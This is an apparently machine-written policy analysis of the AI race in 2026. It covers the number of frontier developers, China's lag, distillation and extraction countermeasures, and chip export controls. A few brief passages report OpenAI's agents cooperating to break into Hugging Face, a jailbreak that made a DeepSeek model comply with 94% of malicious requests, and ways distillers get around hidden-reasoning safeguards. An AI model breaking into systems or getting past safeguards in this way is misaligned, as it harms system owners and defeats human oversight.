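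Competitors can also test one another's models and recognise misleading safety claims. They have a commercial motive to look for faults, but also to exaggerate them, and they cannot examine unreleased models, where new dangers are likely to appear first. Independent evaluators can get more access, as METR did during its weeks inside Anthropic, and a government could require such access even if there were only one developer.

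Some people hope for a "race to the top", in which developers compete to be safer. Forethought says companies might publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and make safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. A business can tell whether an AI agent deletes its files, but no customer can observe a 1% difference in the chance of a global catastrophe, and most of the victims would never have bought the product. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that AI companies' choice of business model can raise or lower users' demand for safety.

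Safety gains can also encourage labs to move faster. When Gan raised the share of compute that every lab used for safety research from 5% to 25%, three racing labs increased capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still fell, from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance was 4%.

The remaining hope is that if one AI goes wrong, others of similar power can detect and stop it. For this to work, the AIs must be different enough not to fail together, and defence must keep up with attack, which is easier in computer security than against a pandemic. The AIs might also cooperate against people. OpenAI's agents did something like this when they broke into Hugging Face, but those agents all came from one company, and rival companies' AIs might behave differently.

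### Merging the Western projects into one

Forethought considers what would happen if Western countries combined their AGI projects into one. Western companies would race each other less, but perhaps not much less, since regulation could restrain them even without a merger and teams inside the combined project might still compete.

Pooling all Western compute in a single project would speed up the project and might give the United States a larger lead over China, which it could use to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying to slow the American one, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A single project could also be more bureaucratic and produce fewer new ideas. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it might find it politically hard to slow down at the critical moment, even with a long lead.

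The effect on information security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government, but it would also be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it sooner and harder. Some weak points, such as staff and buildings, grow with a project's size, so a very large project could have more of them than several smaller projects combined. Forethought thinks that the model weights would be harder to steal but that China would put more effort into stealing them. A merger is therefore more likely to keep powerful AI from criminals and small states than from China.

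A single Western project would have a clearer effect on power. It would concentrate power because it would have no Western rivals, give the public less access to advanced AI, and be closer to the US government. Its designers could let many companies adapt and sell its models, or limit what the project was allowed to do. However, a government could reverse either policy, whereas a company with rivals has to sell its models to survive. Forethought has seen no plan that seems nearly robust enough to stop a project with enormous power from ignoring the checks on it.

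Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but its tentative best guess is bad, because a merger would concentrate power. It recommends working on measures that help whether or not a merger happens, and on ways to avoid the worst version of either outcome.

That guess relies partly on the prediction in Forethought's note that governments could feasibly restrain a race between Western companies. The accord of September 2026, which includes audits but no speed limit, is some evidence that regulation of the race is harder to get than Forethought hoped. This slightly strengthens the case for a merger but doesn't address the worry about power.

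### Whether "few but not one" is the best number

Someone who fears both accidents and a seizure of power may prefer a handful of developers. A calculation with invented numbers shows when that preference is right. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophic accident. A lone developer also has some chance of seizing power, and each additional developer halves that chance. The table gives the probability that either disaster happens.

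| Developers | Lone developer's seizure risk is 5%, accidents independent | Seizure risk is 20%, accidents independent | Seizure risk is 20%, one shared flaw causes all accidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.8% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 12.0% | 18.8% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 15.3% | 18.5% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 22.9% | 23.6% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 40.1% | 5.0% |

A small group of developers is safest only in the middle column. If accidents are independent, adding a second developer lowers the total risk only when a lone developer would have more than about a 9.5% chance of seizing power, which is nearly twice its chance of an accident. If developers share the same flaws, adding more of them always lowers the total risk. Having a few developers can therefore be safer than having one or many, but people who disagree only about the danger of a seizure of power could reasonably prefer one developer or three.

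The calculation leaves out racing, and accounting for it weakens the case for a small group. In Gan's example, the third lab adds 22 percentage points of risk and the fourth only six. Most of the harm from racing comes with the first three labs, and roughly five companies are already at the frontier. Cutting ten developers to five might therefore do little to reduce the risk from racing.

The main advantage of having only a few developers is that they can monitor one another and agree on a common pace. This would let them avoid most of the race while still checking each other's power. Without such an agreement, nearly the full danger of a race remains, and there is less protection against a seizure of power than there would be with more developers. Government control makes the choice harder still, because the authority best placed to make five companies slow down together could also take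 control of all five.

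## How many developers are at the frontier and whether that will last

If most of the harm from racing arises by the time there are three labs, it matters a good deal whether the frontier has two developers or nine. Either number is defensible in late 2026, depending on how many months a company can trail the best model and still count, and on whether models that the public cannot use are included.

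### The count in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists six companies whose best models scored above 50 on the firm's index in mid-July: Anthropic (60), OpenAI (59), Moonshot AI (57), SpaceX (54), Meta (51) and the Chinese company Z.ai (51). Only two companies had scored that high in early June. A count on any one day can miss a company that will soon be in first place. Google was not on the July list, but its Gemini 4 Carbon topped the index by November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then took first place with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

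The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 points on Artificial Analysis's tests in late November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* places OpenAI, Google and Meta between it and Anthropic. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests by then, so this score can't be compared with the 57 points that Moonshot's July model scored.

One can convert a gap in points into months by finding when the leading company first reached the follower's score. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, a Western model comparable to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out in February 2026. Z.ai was therefore about four months behind when it released GLM-5.2 in June, and Meta, with the same score, was about five months behind in July.

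| Furthest a company can be behind the best model | Counting released models | Counting unreleased models too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 3: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 2 or 3 |
| 6 months | 5 to 7: also Meta and SpaceX, perhaps Moonshot AI and Z.ai | 3 to 5 |
| 12 months | At least 9: also DeepSeek and Alibaba | 5 to 9 |

The last column assumes that the leaders' unreleased models are about two months ahead of their public ones. This would put Meta and SpaceX close to the six-month limit and the Chinese companies close to the twelve-month limit. SpaceX's place in the table depends mainly on its July score. Alibaba and DeepSeek belong in the last row because they are close behind on several measures. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in March Anthropic scored 1,503 points, Alibaba 1,449 and DeepSeek 1,424 on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The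 79-point gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek means that voters prefer Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time.

Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, argued in autumn 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. Google's spell in first place is evidence against this, at least for released models. But every company within three months of the best model is American by any of these counts.

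### How far behind China is

Most estimates from 2026 put China's lag slightly below the seven-month average that Epoch AI found. A study by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported by NDTV, put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for Chinese models during most of 2025. A joint US–UK government assessment found Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations.

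The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. The blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on Artificial Analysis' index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. More than half of the Artificial Analysis score came from agent tasks and short coding problems, at which Kimi K3 is unusually good. Epoch AI's index accounts for how hard each test is.

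Even Epoch AI's figure may understate the American lead, because it dates each model by its public release. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The general public had no model with about the same score on Epoch AI's index until Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, three and a half months later. There is evidence that Chinese companies, by contrast, release their models soon after finishing them. For these reasons, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, adds two months to the usual estimate of the lead.

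Chinese models also lag less on tests whose questions are public. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found them four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Tveit Ihle suspects that Chinese developers are tailoring their models to the public tests, possibly without meaning to.

All these estimates measure how long ago an American company reached the level that a Chinese one has now. A forward-looking gap measures how long China will need to match today's best American model, and it is longer than the backward-looking gap if American models are improving faster than Chinese ones. Chinese models will match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, if scaling01's trend lines hold.

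The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and most of which are Chinese, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, measured from late 2024, gaining 8 points would take seven months. The leaders have apparently been improving faster than that, so a four-month lag now means a larger difference in ability than it did before.

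### What keeps companies out

Compute is the main barrier to entry. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A newcomer has to pay for experiments as well as a final training run, and the experiments use more compute. It also has to find the chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that Amazon has told customers it will be short of computing power this year and next, and that companies that signed contracts early will be served first.

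Revenue strengthens the leaders' position because it pays for the next round of compute. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The leaders can also run more copies of better models to speed up their own research. Epoch AI expects this could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same. METR found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, which suggests the effect has begun. On scaling01's trend lines, Anthropic gains 18 points a year on Epoch AI's index, or 25 if Mythos Preview is included, while Moonshot gains about 14. If those rates continued, Moonshot would fall a further three to five months behind each year. Each line is based on only a few models, so the next release could change these figures a lot.

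Mergers and failures have done less to shrink the group. When xAI became part of SpaceX, the number of frontier developers stayed the same because SpaceX had no frontier lab. Microsoft removed a competitor when it hired most of Inflection AI's staff in 2024, but Inflection was already struggling to keep up.

### What lets companies in

Building the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but building one as good as last year's best gets cheaper. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was released in November 2025, only four months after xAI's Grok 4, and scored only about two points below it on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking took less than 1% as much compute to train, though Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, which exaggerates the contrast.

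Using a strong model is getting cheaper too. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a point of Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' index and cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. Low prices help companies that build products on AI more than would-be frontier developers, which have to sell at those prices while paying for their own research.

Releasing a model's weights lets others use its capabilities but doesn't give them the means to build the next model. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 can adapt it and remove its safeguards, but still lacks Moonshot's chips, data and researchers. Few have the hardware even to run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a recommended setup with at least 64 AI chips, and the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points lower on Artificial Analysis' index than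 the best open model overall.

Staff who leave AI developers to found rivals can take ideas with them but need to find their own computing power. Some have succeeded, such as the former OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic in 2021. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, has so far mainly released smaller models that are well below the frontier.

State funding could make up for a Chinese company's lack of revenue, and Epoch AI sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan of a stronger push towards AGI. But money alone would not solve the shortage of chips. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's other supposed advantages would not solve it either. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but cannot use it for AI without chips. It also educates many of the world's best AI researchers,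 but of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

### How followers use the leaders' work

Companies with much less compute stay within months of the frontier partly by fast-following. The simplest way to do this is to learn from the leaders what works. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, several competitors built their own within months, sometimes with far less compute. Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs, talk to each other and publish. Followers can buy training tasks and data sets for much less once the leaders stop paying a premium for them. Spies can steal research secrets or a model's weights.

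Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is the most discussed channel. Much of it is ordinary business. CNAS (2026) notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and that OpenAI sells tools for it. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model in breach of the terms of service.

Distillation has become more valuable because leading developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever worked. This takes a lot of compute, because most attempts teach the model little. A follower can skip much of this trial and error by training on the leader's successful solutions. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives an example from DeepSeek, which trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model. The small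 model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate how much distillation helps China overall. ChinaTalk describes the method. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, and past trends suggest that this should put them about 13 months ahead. Since 16 is four doublings, each doubling of the compute advantage is worth about three and a quarter months:

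13 months ÷ 4 doublings = 3.25 months per doubling

The think tank then estimated from published distillation experiments that distillation cuts Chinese companies' lag by about 6.5 months, as much as quadrupling their chips would. The remaining 6.5 months match the observed gap well.

The match is weaker if the real American lead is nine months, as ChinaTalk believes, because fast-following of every kind would then recover only about four of the 13 months. The 13-month figure is also uncertain. A 16-fold compute advantage would give a lead of about ten months under the relationship between compute and capability that Ho and colleagues measured, which leaves even less for distillation to explain. ChinaTalk argues, however, that 6.5 months is too low because it leaves out the other channels.

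Laboratory evidence suggests that distillation helps followers, but only to a limited extent. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train several smaller ones. The largest came within 3 percentage points of R1 on one mathematics test and within 10 on a science test, but the smallest scored 29% on a harder mathematics test where R1 scored 80%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. A follower would still need to do its own reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well across many kinds of task.

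### Extraction campaigns and attempts to stop them

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models, as Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them, mostly about coding. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, including 151 million collected by Alibaba.

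Epoch AI notes that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, they would add up to more than a trillion tokens. But the number of messages is a poor guide to what the companies gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the likely impact of the first three campaigns very mixed and points out that most distillation is fairly mundane, such as using a model to clean up existing data.

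Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to spot extraction. Anthropic also charges for requests that its model refuses, so that failed attempts cost money. It says early evidence shows a 90–99% fall in the data distillers collect, at a possible cost of 5–7% of its revenue. In OpenAI's tests, the success rate of attempts to recover hidden reasoning fell from 54% to less than 1%. The two companies and Google have also begun sharing information about suspicious activity through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fudan University.

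Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around these measures. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved a lot when trained on this reconstructed reasoning.

Coding is the hardest ability to protect from distillation. Programmers who use Claude need to see the code it writes and the commands it runs, so a distiller can see them too and test whether the code works. This matters for the number of frontier developers because AI research is mostly software work. If followers can keep copying coding ability, they may also get some of the research speed-up that would otherwise let the leaders extend their lead.

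### Whether Chinese companies depend on copying

Chinese companies have made important advances of their own. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says they lead the world in research on making models more efficient, including DeepSeek's method for reducing the memory a model needs while it runs. More than half of the top AI researchers, judged by papers at the field's main conference, are of Chinese origin, though many of them work in the United States.

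Original work by Chinese companies does not necessarily narrow the gap, though, because they publish much of it, and American companies can adopt it and test it at larger scale. To catch up, a follower needs methods that help it more than they help the leader. Distillation is one such method, since the leader has no stronger model to copy.

Distillation is also unlikely to put a company in the lead. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, Zhang argued that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would hardly ever let ByteDance overtake. The blog Interconnected suggests that large technology companies need distillation less than independent labs, which are short of data. Alibaba's 151 million messages are evidence against this, but if it is broadly true, effective countermeasures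 would hurt start-ups such as Moonshot most and leave fewer Chinese companies near the frontier.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that China's lag could almost double without distillation. Tom's Hardware expects a lag of up to nine months if the new safeguards hold and Chinese companies also lose access to rented American chips.

### The 2023 expectation and the strongest forces now

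Hadshar and Lintz thought in 2023 that the number of frontier labs could grow, and it did. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI has found no later model that led for even a third as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the leading model had changed 17 times since February 2024 and that a model typically led for seven weeks.

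Two of the routes they named mattered most. Laggards caught up, especially Google, and strong commercial incentives drew in new companies, including xAI, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, all founded in 2023. The newcomers succeeded because they had rich backers, could follow others' work, or both, not because entry itself had become easier.

The growth has not been steady, either. In July 2026, scaling01 extended the trends on Artificial Analysis' index and projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. By November the Chinese models were well behind again, although part of the change came from the new tests. Rising compute costs and AI-assisted research now seem to affect competition among the leaders most, and both favour companies that are already ahead. For the next year or two, it is reasonable to expect two to five developers to be within six months of the best model,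 released or not. That could change if a smaller company found, or quickly copied, a breakthrough as important as reasoning models.

Behind the frontier, the number of capable developers will probably keep growing, because cheaper training and quick imitation of the leaders have a stronger effect there. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.4 × 10²⁵ in two years, less than GPT-4 took. Even if only two companies remained at the frontier, many more could by then build a model as dangerous as today's best.

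## Whether democratic control of chip supply lowers the risk

Building such a model requires advanced chips, nearly all of which come from a few companies in the United States and allied democracies. The third part of the case for developing AI now is that the world is safer because these countries can withhold chips from others.

### The supply chain, link by link

An AI chip starts as a design. A chip factory then uses lithography machines to print the design onto silicon with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Packaging joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a cloud company installs the finished chips in a data centre.

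| Link | Leading companies | Home countries | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | United States, except Huawei (China) | Together, the large majority of AI computing power |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | 100% |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | Taiwan, South Korea, China | 72.5%, 5.9% and 5.4% of contract chipmaking revenue, second quarter of 2026 |
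| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (first two), United States | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue, second quarter of 2026 |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Largest supplier |
| Cloud | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States | 71% of AI computing power, end of 2025 |

Huawei is among the chip designers, but it is expected to produce far less computing power than Nvidia. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis of the two companies' plans that puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

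The fabrication shares come from The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). They cover every kind of chip that contract manufacturers make, so they understate TSMC's dominance in AI chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts TSMC's share of contract manufacturing for more advanced chips at about 90% in 2020, with Samsung making the rest. A shortage of advanced packaging, in which TSMC is strong, also contributed to the company's large market share, according to UDN's *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

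The shares of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) revenue reported in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) leave no room for a sizable Chinese supplier. China's CXMT had 9% of the wider market for DRAM, the type of memory stacked to make HBM, in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). But China cannot yet make HBM at scale, according to Anthropic's paper.

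Epoch AI estimates that the share of the world's AI computing power owned by five American cloud companies rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google owned the most, largely in chips it designed itself.

A country that wants to make its own AI chips needs every link in the supply chain, so losing any link it can't replace will hold it back. How soon the loss has an effect depends on the link. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that a cloud company can cut off a customer instantly, whereas a customer that owns enough chips can train "model after model". Chipmaking machines give a buyer even more independence. Refusing to sell them has little effect on how many chips a country has this year, but greatly reduces how many it can make later.

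### Why governments can control chips but not algorithms

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI.

Training a frontier model is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that can cover several football fields and use a great deal of electricity. In 2023, there were only around 140 data centres of the size Microsoft used for GPT-4.

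Compute is also excludable: its owner can keep other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. A chip that is busy with one developer's work cannot do another's at the same time. An algorithm, by contrast, can be copied by anyone at almost no cost once it is public. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Officials can count chips and measure their speed and memory, but they have no comparable way to measure a research team's talent. Few companies make advanced chips, so a government has few suppliers to watch, and new ones cannot appear quickly. The extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used to make these chips, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

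A data centre could be hidden underground or inside a factory, and finding one does not reveal what its chips are doing. A single copy of a finished model needs little hardware, so chip controls cannot stop someone from using a model whose weights are stolen or public. Some specialised military and biological models need little computing power even for training. Chip controls therefore work best against training frontier models and running very large numbers of copies.

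Nothing in the four properties favours democracy or safety. They would be just as useful to a dictatorship that happened to own the factories.

### What "democratic control" means in practice

Private companies run the chip supply chain under the laws of several democracies, including Japan, which supplies some of the chipmaking equipment. No joint authority directs these companies. The US government sets most of the rules through export controls, which require companies to get a licence before they sell certain chips or chipmaking tools abroad.

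*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) describes how the first Trump administration urged the Netherlands to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted advanced chips and a much wider range of chipmaking equipment, working with allies on the equipment rules.

The companies and governments involved often want different things. Nvidia argues that Huawei will gain customers if Nvidia sells fewer chips to China. Apple has reportedly lobbied the Trump administration for permission to use CXMT's memory chips, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). President Trump has kept the controls on the most advanced chips but has been willing to let Nvidia sell China its older H200.

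China can also retaliate. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Washington has to be careful because Beijing could restrict exports of rare earths used in missiles and drones. American data centres also use many Chinese components. By September 2026, the administration had held back from tougher measures against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia.

Chip supply is also less accountable to voters than the term "democratic control" implies. American voters elect the president, but officials decide which sales to allow. Dutch and Taiwanese voters have no say in the American rules that limit what ASML and TSMC can sell.

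### The case that Anthropic makes

Anthropic has argued for chip controls more insistently than most AI companies. Chhabra, its head of national security, told a US Senate subcommittee that access to chips and the tools to make them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In September 2026, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres. He predicted that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

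Anthropic stands to gain from chip restrictions on China, because Chinese developers compete with it, often at much lower prices, and would be weaker competitors with fewer chips. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that Amodei wants restrictions to protect his company's advantage. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to check its claims, but does not make them false. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion. Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown but agrees with him that China should not catch up.

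Control of chips could lower the risk of catastrophe by giving democracies a longer lead in which to work on safety, by helping them negotiate and verify an agreement, or by denying autocracies the AI they would need for conquest and repression. A policy that advances one of these aims can undermine another.

### A longer lead to spend on safety

If the United States were two years ahead, Amodei told ChinaTalk, "Maybe we can spend six months of those two years" on making its AI safe. He said it could stay ahead by speeding up or by holding back its rival. Speeding up uses the time that developers need to be careful, whereas export controls could lengthen the lead without using any. He called the trade-offs real and said the plan might be futile.

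The size of a country's lead limits how long it can delay AI development for safety work without being overtaken. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and add eight months of safety work to a project. If Chinese developers keep their pace, they will finish a month earlier. Anthropic estimates in its paper that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would allow two or three times as much delay. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities takes more precautions when its lead is longer.

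A national lead is shared among competing companies. The best American model may be seven months ahead of the best Chinese one, but it has typically stayed in first place for only about seven weeks. A company that stopped for six months would fall behind other American companies long before a Chinese one caught up. Amodei's answer was that a single law can bind all the Western companies. If so, export controls need to be combined with domestic regulation or an agreement between companies, because they cannot make companies more cautious on their own.

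So far, the American lead has not reliably led to caution. Between October 2025 and October 2026, when Chinese models were usually several months behind, METR found that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in speed. Anthropic has since promised to give outside evaluators continuing access, and Amodei wants all frontier developers to slow down. But the government would have to make the others join, and Trump has called the campaign for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also said that the United States was leading and should stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

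These remarks expose a weakness in the argument. Anthropic's paper reasonably says that a close race would make governments reluctant to regulate AI for fear of falling behind. But politicians can raise that fear however long the lead is, and Trump raised it while saying that the United States was ahead. A country with a longer lead can be cautious with less risk of being overtaken, but it may prefer to preserve its lead.

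Amodei himself has given a reason to expect this. Quartz reads his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* as arguing that the rewards of AI are so great that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down.

### Leverage and verification for an agreement

Anthropic also says that prospects for working with China on AI safety are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". A country that is far behind has more to gain from a deal that limits everyone, and the United States could offer chips in return for restraint.

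Offering to relax chip controls in exchange for an agreement works only if the offer is credible and China wants the chips. Anthropic's paper recommends tightening the controls but does not say what China could do to have them relaxed. Controls that will stay in place whatever China does give it no reason to compromise. Beijing has also discouraged purchases of the H200s that Trump was willing to sell, because it wants to build up its own chip industry. Chinese companies seem keener. An executive at a Chinese cloud company described the effect of getting restricted American chips as "huge, really huge". The United States may therefore have more leverage over Chinese companies than over the government that would sign an agreement.

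The argument about verification is stronger. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry of AI chips, limits on how many chips can be linked together, and hardware that lets several parties jointly approve a risky training run. All of these are easier to set up while few factories make the chips. At present, a registry that recorded chips as they left the factories of TSMC and its few competitors would cover nearly all new AI computing power.

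However, verification needs the factories to take part but does not require a ban on sales to China, and a ban may even make it harder. If Chinese companies could buy chips legally, each sale could come with a serial number, a known address and a right of inspection. A smuggled chip has none of these, and a registry run by democracies would not include chips that China makes for itself. Sastry and colleagues list such evasion and decoupling among the risks of controlling compute.

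Chinese critics say the controls also destroy the trust an agreement would need. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, found it contradictory to say that slowing AI worldwide requires China's cooperation while trying to widen the lead over China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institute, raised a similar problem, asking what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power.

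Some evidence suggests that the rivalry affects individual researchers as well as officials. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. Liu expects AI to match him at his own speciality within a year and mourns the loss. Still, he feels he has "no choice" but to join the arms race, and he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His worry about other companies would exist without export controls, so the post is better evidence of distrust than of its cause.

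The most serious danger is that an American lead could provoke a war. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) warns that an overwhelming lead might make China think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so an attack there could also cut off the chips the American lead depends on.

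Defenders of the controls reply that the rivalry came first. Anthropic's paper notes that Beijing launched *Made in China 2025* and a national fund for its chip industry years before the controls. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the two countries would race by default, and that only very convincing evidence of a danger to both would change this. The controls have also not stopped the two governments from planning discussions of frontier AI risks for September 2026.

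The reply is persuasive that China would want its own chips even without the controls, but less persuasive about urgency. A government that expects to lose access to foreign chips must develop its own faster than one that can keep buying them. Officials' public statements are weak evidence, because Beijing would probably denounce the controls whether or not they changed its plans. Beijing's decision to turn down H200s is better evidence, because its companies could have used them.

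### Denying AI power to autocracies

Even if a democratic lead in AI produced no extra caution and no agreement, it might keep dangerous AI from people who would use it for conquest or repression. Anthropic argues in its paper that authoritarian rulers have always depended on human enforcers, and that powerful AI could end that dependence. It also says the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

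Chip controls seem unable to prevent some of the repression that people fear most. Suppose a government wanted a model as large as GPT-5 to read everything that 1.4 billion people write, at 5,000 tokens per person per day. The model would have to read about 80 million tokens per second. This would take 27,000 to 160,000 H100-equivalents running at 30% of their peak speed, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the compute needed per token. DeepSeek alone reportedly had about 50,000 chips by early 2025, though some were weaker than the H100. A smaller model could also do most of the reading with much less compute.

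Giving every citizen a full-time AI minder would take many more chips. At ten tokens per second per citizen, the same arithmetic gives 5 to 28 million H100-equivalents, compared with a world total of about 20 million in March 2026. Chip controls can limit how thoroughly a government automates repression, but they come too late to stop it from starting.

Denial is more promising in computer security, where having the best model first matters a great deal. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, China's government could have found the bugs while nobody else was fixing them. According to scaling01's trend lines, defenders have 11 months before Chinese models match Mythos Preview. They would lose much of this benefit if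 they were slow to install the fixes.

Military power depends on much more than having the best AI model. Bauschard points out that it also requires building drones, finding minerals and training crews, and that one country could lead in AI models while another leads in robotics. Chhabra testified that China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's, and that it can build over 200 times as many ships. A lead in AI might therefore offset China's industrial strength rather than let democracies dominate. This strengthens the case for denying China chips for someone who fears a Chinese attack, and weakens it for someone who thinks the United States is already secure.

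Anthropic's paper gives another reason for denying China chips: Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often release their models' weights, which lets users remove any remaining safeguards. This is good evidence about misuse by criminals and terrorists, but weaker evidence about loss of control, where the best-known warning so far came from OpenAI's agents.

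### Whether democracies might misuse the control

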